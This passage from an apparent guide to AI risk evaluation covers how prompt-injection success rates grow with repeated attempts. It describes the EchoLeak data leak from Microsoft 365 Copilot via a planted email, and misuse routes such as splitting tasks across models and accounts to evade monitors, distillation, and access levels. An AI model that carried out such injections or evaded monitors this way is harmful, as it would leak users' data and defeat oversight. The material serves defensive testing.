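With *p* = 1% and *k* = 100, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A developer could truthfully say that the agent resists 99% of attacks, or that an attacker who tries 100 times has a nearly two-in-three chance of succeeding at least once.

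Real attempts don't follow the formula exactly. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from a test by the security company Gray Swan at three attempt counts. The last column shows what the formula predicts from the first result.

| Attempts | Measured success | Predicted if independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

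The gap probably exists because some test cases are much easier to break than others. Suppose the average success rate is 1%, but half the cases have a rate of 2% and the other half can't be broken. After 100 attempts on each case, the attacker will have broken about 43% of them, not 63%. If instead one case in a hundred always breaks and the rest never do, the figure stays at 1% no matter how many attempts the attacker makes. Uneven difficulty would also explain why the institute's average stopped at 80% after 25 attempts, when the formula predicts almost 100%.

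An attacker who learns from failures may succeed more often than the formula predicts. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models. For every model, successes grew roughly in line with attempts, with no sign of levelling off. Testers who want the result for 100 attempts therefore have to run all 100, rather than calculate it from the result for one.

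### Choosing the number of attempts

The right number of attempts depends on the threat profile, especially on how often the attacker can reach the same victim. In pathway 4, the outsider might get ten emails into one person's inbox before a filter blocks them or a colleague notices, so ten attempts per test case would be reasonable. In pathway 5, each of the agent's visits to the web page is an attempt, and the page's owner can rewrite the page between visits.

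Anyone who can buy the product can also practise attacking their own copy for as long as they can pay for it, then send the victim only the attack that works best. To imitate this, staff should give the testers a generous practice budget, then have them stop changing the attack and count how often it succeeds in a few deliveries on new tasks. The institute did something similar when it held back some of the office tasks.

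Someone who doesn't care which company pays can try thousands of companies once each and will succeed many times, even at a 1% success rate. The fraud team should therefore report both the risk to one customer over the chosen number of attempts and the expected number of successes across all customers.

With 100 pairs and ten attempts each, the test takes 1,000 runs. If the team can't do that many, it should be cautious about cutting pairs, because repeated attacks on one pair reveal little about the others.

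A large set of attacks can also contain very few distinct techniques. Help Net Security describes an experiment in which researchers retrained a small model separately on the successful attacks found by each of two automated tools. One tool had found 7,132 and the other 4,282, but the model trained on the larger set was easier to hijack. New attacks broke it in up to 19 of 40 difficult cases, compared with 11 for the other model. The researchers attribute this at least partly to the larger set repeating the same few tricks in different words. The sample is small, but the same pattern appeared in three of the four comparisons, so testers should report how many different techniques they tried as well as how many attacks.

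### Results from 2026

Developers publish injection results in *system cards*, the safety reports that accompany a new model. A comparison by VentureBeat found that Anthropic reported results for four surfaces (general tool use, coding, browsing, and computer use, which means operating a screen with a mouse and keyboard), with results at several attempt counts for some of them. OpenAI reported a single score for known attacks through connectors, which link a model to outside services such as email. Google had published no injection results for the models in the comparison.

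Most of the figures below are therefore for Anthropic's Claude models. They come from Anthropic, VentureBeat, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, and *Prompt Injection Robustness*, an unofficial transcription of a system card. The last row is from the public competition.

| Surface | System | Attack success | What the percentage counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
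| Browser | Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0%, or 1.4% with improved safeguards | All attacks, with 100 attempts allowed per environment | Anthropic |
| Browser | Claude Opus 4.6 | 80%, or 7% with safeguards | Apparently 148 test cases | *Prompt Injection Robustness* |
| Browser | Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 129 scenarios | The Decoder |
| Coding | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | Success within 200 attempts | VentureBeat |
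| Computer use | Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8%, then 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards | One attempt, then success within 200 | VentureBeat |
| Computer use | Claude Mythos Preview | 0.4% | One attempt | *Prompt Injection Robustness* |
| Coding, computer use, other tools | 13 models | 2.5%, 3.1%, 4.8% | All attempts in the competition | Dziemian and colleagues |

Opus 4.6 resisted every attack as a coding agent, but a persistent attacker usually succeeded when the model operated a screen. A good result in coding tests therefore doesn't show that a browser agent is safe, even if both use the same model.

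The first two rows apparently use different measures. The 8% for Opus 4.6's predecessor is a share of attacks, while the 80% for Opus 4.6 is apparently a share of test cases, so the gap doesn't establish that Opus 4.6 was ten times as vulnerable in a browser. An attacker with many tries can break most cases even when most individual attacks fail. Similarly, in the competition, only 0.5% of attempts against Opus 4.5 succeeded, but those successes covered 13 of the 37 scenarios, or 35%.

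Comparing developers is harder still, because they test different surfaces, attacks and safeguards and define success differently. In nearly every scenario in the competition, an attack succeeded only if the agent's final reply also hid what had happened, so attacks a user would have noticed didn't count. Participants also had unusual advantages, since they could see the preceding conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. Dziemian and colleagues warn against reading their rates as measures of security in real use.

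Independent evaluators avoid some of these problems by testing all the models the same way. In December 2026 Gray Swan launched a public tracker of model safety. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon did best on prompt injection, where attackers succeeded within 15 attacks 2.3% and 2.5% of the time. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, whose weights anyone can download, did worst at 94.3%. Small details of the method are unlikely to explain a gap that wide.

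In October, Google had reported 0.7% for Argon and 0% for Carbon on a Gray Swan benchmark, according to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors* (2026), so the two sources disagree about which model is safer. OpenAI's figures use another unit. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports a "robustness" score, which a reader can't convert into an attack success rate at a given number of attempts without knowing how OpenAI calculated it.

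An attack success rate of zero also needs careful interpretation. Heaton's *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (2026) describes a test that Anthropic commissioned of its coding agent, in which no attacks succeeded across 72 scenarios run ten times each. A security researcher then designed a targeted attack that worked roughly 60% to 80% of the time, though on a small sample. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) acknowledges that the company's latest models have saturated the commonly used robustness tests, and describes a model that OpenAI trained to find new attacks.

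The figures are most useful for tracking progress on a single test. On one Gray Swan test, the attack success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5, according to The Decoder. This is an improvement if the test stayed the same, but neither number is the chance that a particular company's agent will be hijacked.

### EchoLeak and the combination of tools

Like the GitHub incident, the best-documented leak from an office assistant depended on a combination of features. The company Aim Security found it in January 2025 in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which can search a worker's emails and files, and named it EchoLeak. An outsider sent an ordinary-looking email containing instructions for Copilot. When the worker later asked Copilot a question, it could retrieve the email along with confidential material and put some of that material into a web address in its answer.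 The worker's software then contacted the address automatically, which sent the data to the attacker without the worker clicking anything.

Microsoft fixed the fault in May 2025, before Aim Security made it public in June, and reported no sign that anyone had used it against customers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives Microsoft's severity score as 9.3 out of 10, while a US government database gives 7.5.

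The leak required three things together: access to private data, a way to send data out, and exposure to outside content, which let an emailed instruction reach Copilot. A team that tested these features one at a time, or even in pairs, would have found no leak. Pathway 5 requires the same combination, so its test must give the agent the browser, the private letters and the email account at once.

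The outgoing route was also easy to overlook. As Reddy and Gujral note, Copilot couldn't send email on its own, so a list of its sending tools would have missed the route, which was the display of its answers on screen. Testers should record every connection that leaves the system, not just sent messages. Where they record also matters, because in ShadowLeak, a related attack on ChatGPT's research agent, the data left from the provider's servers, where the customer's own monitoring might not detect it.

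Some harmful injections don't require this combination. In pathway 4, a planted email and an account that can send messages are enough, because a false payment request needn't contain anything secret.

### Whether design can limit the damage

A security engineer might object that the attack success rate hardly matters if a hijacked model can't do much harm. Developers can give the agent fewer permissions, keep outside content away from powerful tools, or have ordinary software check each action. If such a limit holds, it prevents the same harms however many times an attacker tries, whereas with any success rate above zero, repeated attempts make a hijacking more likely.

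Debenedetti and colleagues found some support for this in AgentDojo. They had the model choose the tools it needed before it read any outside content. A request to summarise email requires only a tool for reading, so the model had no tool for carrying out a planted instruction to send something. With this filter, the attack success rate was 7.5%.

But in 17% of the test cases, the tools needed for the user's task were also enough for the attack. Pathway 4 has this problem whenever the user asks the agent to reply to email. The filter also fails when the choice of tools depends on something the agent has to read first. In a long session, an attacker could plant an instruction to wait for a task that provides the right tool.

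Stricter designs have one part of the system plan the work and another, isolated part read the outside content. Even these can't stop an instruction that only changes an answer, such as a hotel listing that gets the agent to recommend that hotel. In the fraud example, an email could likewise make the agent report the wrong account number for a supplier.

Limits also make a product less useful. Reddy and Gujral think a hard separation between outside email and internal documents could have blocked EchoLeak, but Copilot might then have missed relevant information. Attackers can also get around limits. Copilot's software loaded images only from approved addresses, but EchoLeak used an approved Microsoft service that could fetch data from elsewhere.

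The objection is right about where developers should put much of their effort. Dziemian and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from attacks that worked on many models with only small changes, which suggests a weakness that training one model won't remove. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* recommends having software check every tool call against the user's permissions and having a person approve payments and data exports. But approval is weaker than a fixed rule, because the user in pathway 11 approves a request whose summary leaves out the changed account number.

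Staff can test any limits the developer chooses without finding an attack that works on the model. They replace the model with a short script that always does what the attacker wants, and see what gets out. For example, the developer might block emails to any address the user hasn't approved. If the script can't get the private letters to a stranger by any route, pathway 5 no longer depends on how often the model follows instructions on a web page. The rule doesn't help with pathway 4, because colleagues are approved recipients, so testing that pathway still requires the 100 pairs and the ten attempts.

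## Testing indirect access to the model's capabilities

The last of the developer's five tests is for pathway 8, in which the chat product refuses a fraudster, who then goes to the cloud company's version because it lacks the same filters. More tests of the chat product can't measure this, because the fraudster no longer uses it. There are at least seven ways to gain from a model without openly asking the tested product for the harmful thing:

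- *Splitting a task*: someone asks for harmless-looking parts and puts the answers together, as in pathway 7.
- *Combining models*: a capable model that refuses harmful requests does the hard but innocent work, and a weaker model that doesn't refuse does the rest.
- *Fine-tuning services*: some developers let customers train a hosted model further on their own data, which can weaken its refusals.
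- *Copying outputs*: someone collects a model's answers in bulk and trains another model on them, which is called *distillation*.
- *Resellers and shared accounts*: the request comes through somebody else's account, so the developer doesn't know who is asking.
- *Open or stolen weights*: anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines and remove its safeguards.
- *Staff access*: employees and contractors may be able to use versions without safeguards, and so may anyone who takes over their accounts.

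### Combining a model that refuses with one that doesn't

Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, tested whether two models can do together what neither does alone. Under their definition of misuse, an attacker may consult any of the models in a set, in any order, and succeeds if any output meets the harmful goal. If the set contains only one model, this is an ordinary misuse test.

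In their main experiment, they tried to produce working programs with a deliberate security hole. They used 100 programming problems with three possible holes each, for a total of 300 tasks. The strong models were three versions of Anthropic's Claude 3, and the weak ones were five open-weight models from Meta and Mistral AI. A strong model did the difficult, harmless programming, and a weak one did the easy, harmful part. GPT-4 then judged whether the program worked and contained the hole.

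Each model also tried the tasks alone, once in a single step and once with the task divided into parts. The divided version shows whether a gain comes from combining two models or just from dividing the task. The table gives each weak model's better solo result and its result when combined with Claude 3 Opus, the most capable of the three Claude models.

| Weak model | Best result alone | With Claude 3 Opus | Gain in points |
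|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 10.0% | 10.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 4.0% | 4.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.3% | 42.7% | 39.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 49.7% | 25.4 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 31.3% | 6.0 |

Opus never succeeded alone because it nearly always refused. Llama 2 70B usually responded but could rarely do the programming. The gain from combining models depended heavily on the pair. The 6-point gain with Mixtral could be chance, since the standard error of the difference is about 3.7 points. A team that tried only that pair might have concluded that combining models hardly matters.

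Combining models also raised success rates on other tasks. On 130 hacking scripts, Mixtral alone succeeded 10.8% of the time and Opus alone 1.5%, but together they succeeded 21.5% of the time. For explicit images in unrealistic settings, neither of two image models succeeded more than 2% of the time alone, but the pair reached 30%. The researchers graded these images themselves, without knowing which system had made them. An experiment on manipulative tweets also found a gain, but it used simulated readers, so it is weak evidence about real ones.

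The main weaknesses are that a model wrote the programming and hacking tasks and another model graded the results. The researchers also didn't try very hard to jailbreak the strong models, so a determined attacker might not have needed a second model. Still, a jump from 3% to 43% is too large for modest grading errors to explain.

Claude contributed only ordinary, secure code to each successful program. A grader who read only Claude's replies would have found nothing wrong, and better refusal training wouldn't have helped, because the requests Claude received were harmless. To detect this kind of misuse, testers have to grade what the models produce together.

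### A benchmark of covert misuse

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) argues that most misuse tests can't show what a strong model adds. Some questions are so easy that a web search or a freely available model can answer them. Others are so harmless that strong models answer them when asked directly, so nobody would need a covert method. The paper also reports that strong models released after Claude 3 didn't refuse the example tasks that Jones and colleagues had published.

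They therefore had a model write thousands of multiple-choice questions and kept about 1% of them. They kept a question only if several strong models with few safeguards agreed on the answer, a safety-trained model refused the question, and weak models got it wrong in at least four of five runs. This left 50 questions on biology, and the researchers made another 15 on cybersecurity in the same way.

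A weak model, Qwen2.5-7B, then broke each question into harmless-looking parts, sent them to a strong model, and worked out an answer from the replies. The researchers compared this with four conventional jailbreaks and allowed every method 12 calls to the strong model per question. The table shows results for three of the seven strong models.

| Strong model | Asked openly | Best jailbreak | Best result from splitting |
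|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |

Splitting had the largest advantage over jailbreaks with GPT-5, which refused nearly everything. With Gemini, which often answered openly, jailbreaks worked better.

The rise from 1.3% to 50.6% makes GPT-5's contribution look larger than it was. A refusal counts as a wrong answer, while someone who guesses among four options is right 25% of the time. The paper's own formula for *misuse uplift* avoids this problem by comparing the attack with the weak model instead:

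uplift = (success rate of the attack) − (success rate of the weak model alone)

When Qwen did every step itself, including answering the parts, it scored roughly 28% to 33%. GPT-5 therefore added about 20 points rather than 49. Because the test had only 50 questions, the true score on similar questions could be about 14 points above or below the measured 50.6%.

The gain on the cybersecurity questions was smaller. Brown and colleagues attribute this partly to the strong models refusing fewer of them. Fewer refusals would explain a smaller gain over asking openly, but not a smaller uplift, because the uplift formula doesn't include the result of asking openly. The weak model may have been worse at splitting these questions, or the strong models' knowledge may have helped less. Fifteen questions are too few to tell, since each one changes the score by almost 7 points.

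The biology result shows that a model can refuse almost every harmful question and still supply much of what someone needs to answer them. The questions are multiple-choice and the answer key is what several models agreed on, so the result doesn't show that anyone could carry out the work in a laboratory.

### One reply, one account or many

Splitting is also a problem for *monitors*, the software that looks for misuse after release, because many judge one message or conversation at a time. A common measure of their performance is the *AUC*, the chance that a monitor gives a randomly chosen harmful case a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect monitor scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. In the covert-misuse benchmark, a standard classifier scored 0.71 on jailbreak prompts but only 0.60 on the parts of split questions. After training on examples of the same attack, it scored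 0.76 on the parts.

The researchers then had classifiers judge the most suspicious prompts in an account's history together. The trained classifier's score improved only from 0.76 to 0.79, but a larger model's score improved from 0.71 to 0.86. False alarms rose sharply when only a small share of an account's prompts were harmful.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) supports the same conclusion with more models. On split tasks, all nine models compared scored 0.03 to 0.09 higher in AUC when judging the whole history rather than single messages. But the study's monitors also flagged 15% to 57% of harmless cases designed to resemble harmful ones. A test of monitoring therefore needs innocent histories that look suspicious, such as that of a debt collector who sends hundreds of payment reminders.

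An attacker with several accounts can divide up the work so that no single account's history looks suspicious. In an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, the attackers had Claude work against about thirty targets in small, innocent-looking steps, and Anthropic identified the misuse by combining evidence from separate sessions. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) tests this problem. An open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, solved none of a set of difficult hacking exercises by itself. When it directed copies of the stronger GPT-5.2, none of which saw the whole task, it solved 37% to 40%. At modest false-alarm rates, a standard monitor caught almost every attack that stayed within one conversation but only about 20% of attacks split up this way.

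*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that groups similar activity from different accounts and examines suspicious groups together. With 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, it caught 66% of the attacks and wrongly flagged about 1.5% of harmless conversations. The standard monitor caught 55% with the same false alarm rate. The new monitor is an improvement, but it still misses a third of the attacks, and a service with a million harmless conversations a day would have about 15,000 false alarms. The paper concludes that monitoring requests isn't enough if the service can't link an attacker's identities, and that developers also need measures such as reliable identity checks or a cost for opening new accounts.

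The unit of testing therefore depends on what staff want to know. A single reply is enough to test whether the model refuses an open request. A test of monitoring needs whole account histories, and groups of accounts if the threat profile includes someone who can open several. To find out how much the model helps an attacker, staff need to grade the final result from the set of models the attacker would use.

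### Large-scale copying of outputs

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of training their own models on Claude's answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, with MiniMax responsible for more than 13 million of the exchanges. The companies reached Claude through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed requests made to copy Claude with other customers' requests. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

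The numbers grew during the year. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), Anthropic attributed copying to seven Chinese laboratories and linked more than 151 million exchanges between May and July, from more than 3,500 accounts, to Alibaba alone. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) adds that the accounts all used the same fixed prompt, which let Anthropic link them.

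In the February campaigns, the average account made fewer than 700 exchanges in total, which a busy legitimate customer could easily exceed. The accounts linked to Alibaba averaged about 43,000 each over three months. A per-account usage limit might have caught much of the later campaign but very little of the earlier ones. Anthropic says the individual prompts could look harmless and that the pattern became clear only across many accounts.

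Some people may also have used Claude without knowing it. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed their customers' requests to Claude and kept the answers as training data. Exame reports that Moonshot showed some of those answers to customers who thought they were using Moonshot's Kimi model. A fraudster on such a service would have reached Claude without an Anthropic account, and Anthropic would have had little chance of identifying them.

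The US government made similar accusations. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI name six companies and list their routes to American models, including cloud providers, resellers and premium subscriptions shared among teams of developers. They advise developers to compare activity with cloud companies and other providers, since the copying is spread over all of them. However, the advisory says that DeepSeek copied Claude Sonnet 4.5 by mid-2025, but Anthropic didn't release that model until September of that year.

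China rejects the claims, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026), and Anthropic has a commercial interest in making them. Fortune's (2026) report on the February accusations pointed out that the line between copying and normal practice is unclear. Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. The number of exchanges also doesn't show how much ability the copies gained.

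Copying a model by training another on its output matters for the scope of an evaluation, because the copy is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. The developer can test how much of the model's output a hired team can collect before a monitor notices, and whether a small model trained on that output gets better at the tasks in the threat profiles. These tests would miss some copying. Tom's Hardware reports that foreign buyers also purchase logs of legitimate users' conversations with American models, and a monitor would find nothing unusual in those conversations.

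### Finding the lowest level of access that is enough

To compare these routes, staff can order tests by level of access and look for the lowest level at which testers succeed. The table lists possible levels of access to the developer's model.

| Level | Access | What it adds to the level above it in the table |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One account on the chat product | |
| 2 | One account on the programming interface | The tester's own instructions, and automated requests |
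| 3 | One account on the cloud company's version | No filters |
| 4 | Many accounts, or a reseller | No single history that links the requests |
| 5 | Fine-tuning service | Changes to how the model behaves |
| 6 | Staff access | A version trained not to refuse |
| 7 | Full weights | Freedom from every control the developer has |

The last step is the only one that can't be undone. Once someone has downloaded the weights, the developer loses monitoring and the other controls that *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists, such as limiting the number of requests, cutting off a customer and updating safeguards.

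Before testing starts, staff need to set the tasks, the success threshold, and the testers' time and budget, and keep them the same at every level. They should also run the tasks at level 0, where testers have only publicly available tools, such as search engines and open-weight models. If testers succeed at level 0, an attacker doesn't need the developer's model. Testers at the other levels should have the same open-weight models, since real attackers can combine them with whatever access they get.

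Staff need only three tests to cover all seven levels. There are eight possible answers, including the one where nobody succeeds at any level, and each test can rule out about half of them. Staff could start at level 4, then test level 2 if the testers succeed or level 6 if they fail. A third test gives the answer. If staff expect the testers to fail even with the full weights, they should start at level 7, just as they would test the strongest configuration first.

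Either way, each level has to include everything the levels below it offer. Someone with the weights but only an ordinary computer might run the model a hundred times more slowly than the developer, and wouldn't have the developer's tools. Testers at level 7 therefore need hardware and tools comparable to the developer's, or they could fail at tasks a customer at level 2 can do.

An early wrong result also sends the search in the wrong direction. If each test has a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that all three are right is 0.9³, or about 73%. It makes sense to repeat the test with new tasks at the apparent answer and the level just below it.

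The level at which testers first succeed helps the developer decide where to put safeguards. If they first succeed at level 3, the developer should talk to the cloud company about filters. If they first succeed at level 4, identity checks may help more than better refusals would. If they first succeed at level 6, the developer urgently needs to control which employees can use the unprotected version. If they succeed only at level 7, the main questions are whether to release the weights and how well the developer protects them from theft.

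### How long a route stays useful

Open-weight models eventually catch up with closed ones, so a closed model that refuses harmful requests is useful to an attacker only until they do. Brown and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that open-weight models had historically trailed closed ones by at least six months, and note that the gap was closing. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) also describes the gap as much narrower than it was. When OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical know-how in biology.

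The covert-misuse benchmark shows how this affects uplift. The researchers repeated the biology test with stronger open-weight models in place of Qwen2.5-7B:

| Open-weight model | Alone | With GPT-5 | Uplift in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 68% | 78% | 10 |
| Qwen3-235B | 73% | 73% | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 34% | 71% | 37 |

Qwen3-235B gained nothing measurable from GPT-5, although the margin of error is about 6 points. Llama gained a lot, but its score without GPT-5 was low partly because it refused some of the questions. An attacker could probably remove those refusals with a little fine-tuning, and Llama would then need less help.

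Jones and colleagues predicted that misuse of combined models would get worse as both the weak and the strong models improved. The later results are consistent with this, because all the pairs in this table succeeded more often than Qwen2.5-7B had with GPT-5. But the closed model accounts for a smaller share of that success as the open-weight model improves.

A developer could use this to set priorities. A route that gives an attacker only knowledge or good writing may matter for six months or less, so a test that takes a year to prepare isn't worth starting. The developer should measure the gap for the specific skill, because a general estimate may be badly wrong for it. Routes that depend on the developer's fast hardware, private data or tools may last longer, since an attacker who downloads an equally good model doesn't get any of those. When an open-weight model makes a route obsolete,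 the attacker can still cause the same harm by using that model, which nobody monitors.

### Whether a developer should answer for other models

A developer might reasonably object to testing its model in combination with others, because it didn't build the other models, can't change them, and may not know which ones an attacker uses. As with phishing emails, it could prevent this misuse only by making its model refuse ordinary work. Criminals also use search engines and textbooks, and nobody expects the companies that produce them to test every way they could be combined with other tools.

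The objection is persuasive about blame, but a developer can measure what its model contributes without accepting responsibility for what others contribute. Staff keep the other models the same, run the tasks with and without their own model, and compare the final results. If the difference is close to zero, they have a good reason not to restrict the route. If it is large, they could check identities or monitor groups of accounts instead of refusing innocent requests. Jones and colleagues accept that the benefits of an ability may outweigh the harm it makes possible.

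Choosing the baseline is the harder problem, as it was when the developer decided which channels to test. Claude 3 Sonnet, a cheaper model than Opus from the same company, reached 39.3% with Llama 2 70B. Opus therefore added 39 points if no other strong model was available, but only 3 if Sonnet was.

Staff should report both figures and name the models in each comparison. They also shouldn't use only the company's earlier releases as a baseline, because small increases can add up, as OpenAI recognised with ChatGPT agent. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that most current evaluations don't systematically compare models with what is already available, and warns that a comparison at release doesn't show how much harm a model could do later.

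For pathway 8, the staff had planned to check whether messages from the cloud version fool more people than the templates that fraudsters already copy. They should add the best open-weight model as another comparison. Suppose fraud investigators read 200 messages of each kind, without knowing where they came from, and judge how many would probably deceive the recipient. *The results below are invented.*

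| Source of the messages | Judged likely to deceive |
|---|---|
| Templates | 15% |
| Open-weight model | 44% |
| Open-weight model and cloud version together | 52% |

The cloud version and the open-weight model together do 37 points better than the templates, but only 8 points better than the open-weight model alone. The standard error of that 8-point difference is √[(0.44 × 0.56 + 0.52 × 0.48)/200], or about 5 points, so the 95% interval runs from about −2 to 18. The cloud version may add nothing or a lot to what a fraudster can download. To narrow the interval to 4 points either side, the staff would need about 1,200 messages of each kind. That may cost more than asking the cloud company to add the missing filters. If so, the developer should ask for the filters and use the test to check that they work.

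## Testing products that others build on the model

The developer chose to monitor two pathways that run through other companies' products: a fraudster's fake bank helpline (pathway 9) and a shop's AI assistant that reveals order details before checking who is calling (pathway 10). The developer's five tests provide little evidence about either product, because a company that builds on a model can change nearly everything around the model.

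### What changes in somebody else's product

The builder gives the model new instructions. If a shop tells its assistant to solve every problem in the first reply, the model may skip the identity check to comply, and the model's developer never tested it with that instruction. The shop also connects the model to tools and data that the developer doesn't have, such as the shop's order records.

Filters and approval steps may be lost when others build products on the model. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026), a survey of 30 widely used agents, found that platforms for building agents generally offer guardrails as optional modules. One of these platforms, HubSpot's Breeze, lets a business create an agent by filling in a template. By default, a person must approve the agent's actions, but an agent triggered automatically, for instance by a change to a record, can work in the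 background without approval.

The people talking to the model change too. Someone who signs up for a chat product knows that a model is answering, while a shop's customer may not. For 21 of the 30 agents, Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of telling people by default that they were dealing with an AI. Business platforms generally leave this disclosure to the company that uses them. The shop's customers may also be more vulnerable than the developer's testers assumed, which can make the same answer less safe, as Kempermann and colleagues found with health and financial advice.

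Finally, the builder can give the model new powers, such as publishing or making payments. These can increase the harm even if the model makes no more mistakes than before. Suppose the shop's assistant receives 5,000 false refund claims a month and accepts 1% of them. A clerk may catch those 50 mistakes if the assistant can only write replies, but if it can pay refunds averaging €80, the shop loses €4,000 a month.

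A builder can also make a model safer. Breeze agents mostly work with a company's internal databases and tools, which limits what they can do to outsiders. NIST warns that a cheap early test may suggest a dangerous ability that doesn't appear under more realistic conditions. The developer's results could therefore overstate the risk of a product with few tools and strict payment checks.

### Who can test what

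Four parties could test a product such as the shop's assistant, and each lacks something the others have.

| Party | What it can test | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The model with every safeguard off, and sample products of its own | The builder's instructions, data and users, and often any knowledge that the product exists |
| Cloud reseller | The version it sells, with its own filters on and off, and patterns of use across its customers | The version trained not to refuse, and any tools that customers run elsewhere |
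| Builder | The finished product, with its real instructions, tools and permissions | Inside knowledge of the model, and often staff who know how to attack it |
| Outside evaluator | Any product it can obtain, and several products in the same way | Logs, instructions and permission to attack, unless a company grants them |

HubSpot's Breeze uses only OpenAI's models, so an agent that a business builds with it depends on OpenAI, HubSpot and the business. Staufer and colleagues describe such an agent as a joint product of the platform and the business, neither of which fully controls or can see what the other contributed. For example, HubSpot can't anticipate every use of the agent, and the business can't inspect the model.

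Staufer and colleagues think regulators and buyers who see only the model's documentation may feel safer than they should, because an agent's behaviour depends on its tools and on how much it is allowed to do on its own. They accept that evaluation could be simpler because nearly all the agents in the survey rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. One could argue that model developers should therefore do most of the testing, since a thorough test of three model families would benefit almost everyone and a small company is unlikely to employ anyone who can test a model well.

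Who should run a test depends on what is being tested. The developer is best placed to test whether the model can keep up a long deception, since that takes skilled testers and a version of the model without refusals. A shop that builds an assistant on the model has to test whether the assistant checks a caller's identity before reading out an order, because that depends on the shop's instructions and database.

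The developer can still do most of the preparation. It could write 100 calls in which someone asks for another customer's order, add matching dummy records, and give the set to every builder. The shop would then need only a copy of its product and somebody to check the transcripts. NIST similarly suggests that builders start from information the developer shares and look closely at their own safeguards and monitoring. For the test to stay useful, the developer or the cloud company must also tell the shop when the model changes.

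This arrangement doesn't work for pathway 9, because the builder of the fake helpline is the criminal. Only the developer, the cloud company or an outsider could test whether the model will pose as a bank when instructed to.

### What companies disclose about their agents

The survey provides some evidence of what companies do in practice. Staufer and colleagues recorded 45 pieces of information about each of the 30 agents, as of 31 December 2025, looking for details of the agent itself rather than the model underneath. The agents were 12 chat products with tools, 5 browser agents and 13 business platforms.

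They found no results from the company's own safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents, and no information about third-party testing for 23. Four agents had their own system cards: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. (A case study in the same paper counts only two, but the paper's findings name all four.) All four come from companies that also develop the underlying model, so none of the system cards covers a product built on another company's model.

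Companies disclosed the least about the safety of business platforms. Information was missing for 66% of these platforms' safety entries, compared with 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat products. Many of the companies that make business platforms treat safety mainly as data security and compliance. HubSpot, for example, reports that an outside firm tried to break into Breeze, but gives no method or results.

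Comet, a browser agent from the search company Perplexity, works with very little human involvement once it has a task. Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation of Comet itself, although Perplexity had published research on preventing prompt injection. In 2025, outside researchers found several ways to hijack Comet, including by putting instructions on a web page.

These figures cover only the testing that companies disclose, and some companies have probably run tests that they haven't published. Staufer and colleagues used public information and whatever companies told them, and they distinguish "none found" from "none". They gave companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 agents' developers offered substantial comments. The figures are also a year old, and they exclude specialised products like the shop's assistant.

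Still, a buyer can't rely on undisclosed tests. In the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, Staufer criticizes many developers for concentrating on the language model and publishing little or nothing about the safety of the agent built on it. A company that wants to use one of these agents will usually have to ask the seller for results or run its own tests.

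### Grok's image editing inside X

The best evidence about what an integration can add to a model's harm comes from the social network X. According to *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes*, an analysis by the law firm CMS, xAI created the chatbot Grok for general use, and X then embedded a version in its platform, where it reached a much wider audience. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada treats X Corp. as the platform's operator and X.AI LLC as the chatbot's developer. Both were Elon Musk's companies, so X had closer ties to the model's developer than most companies that build on a model do.

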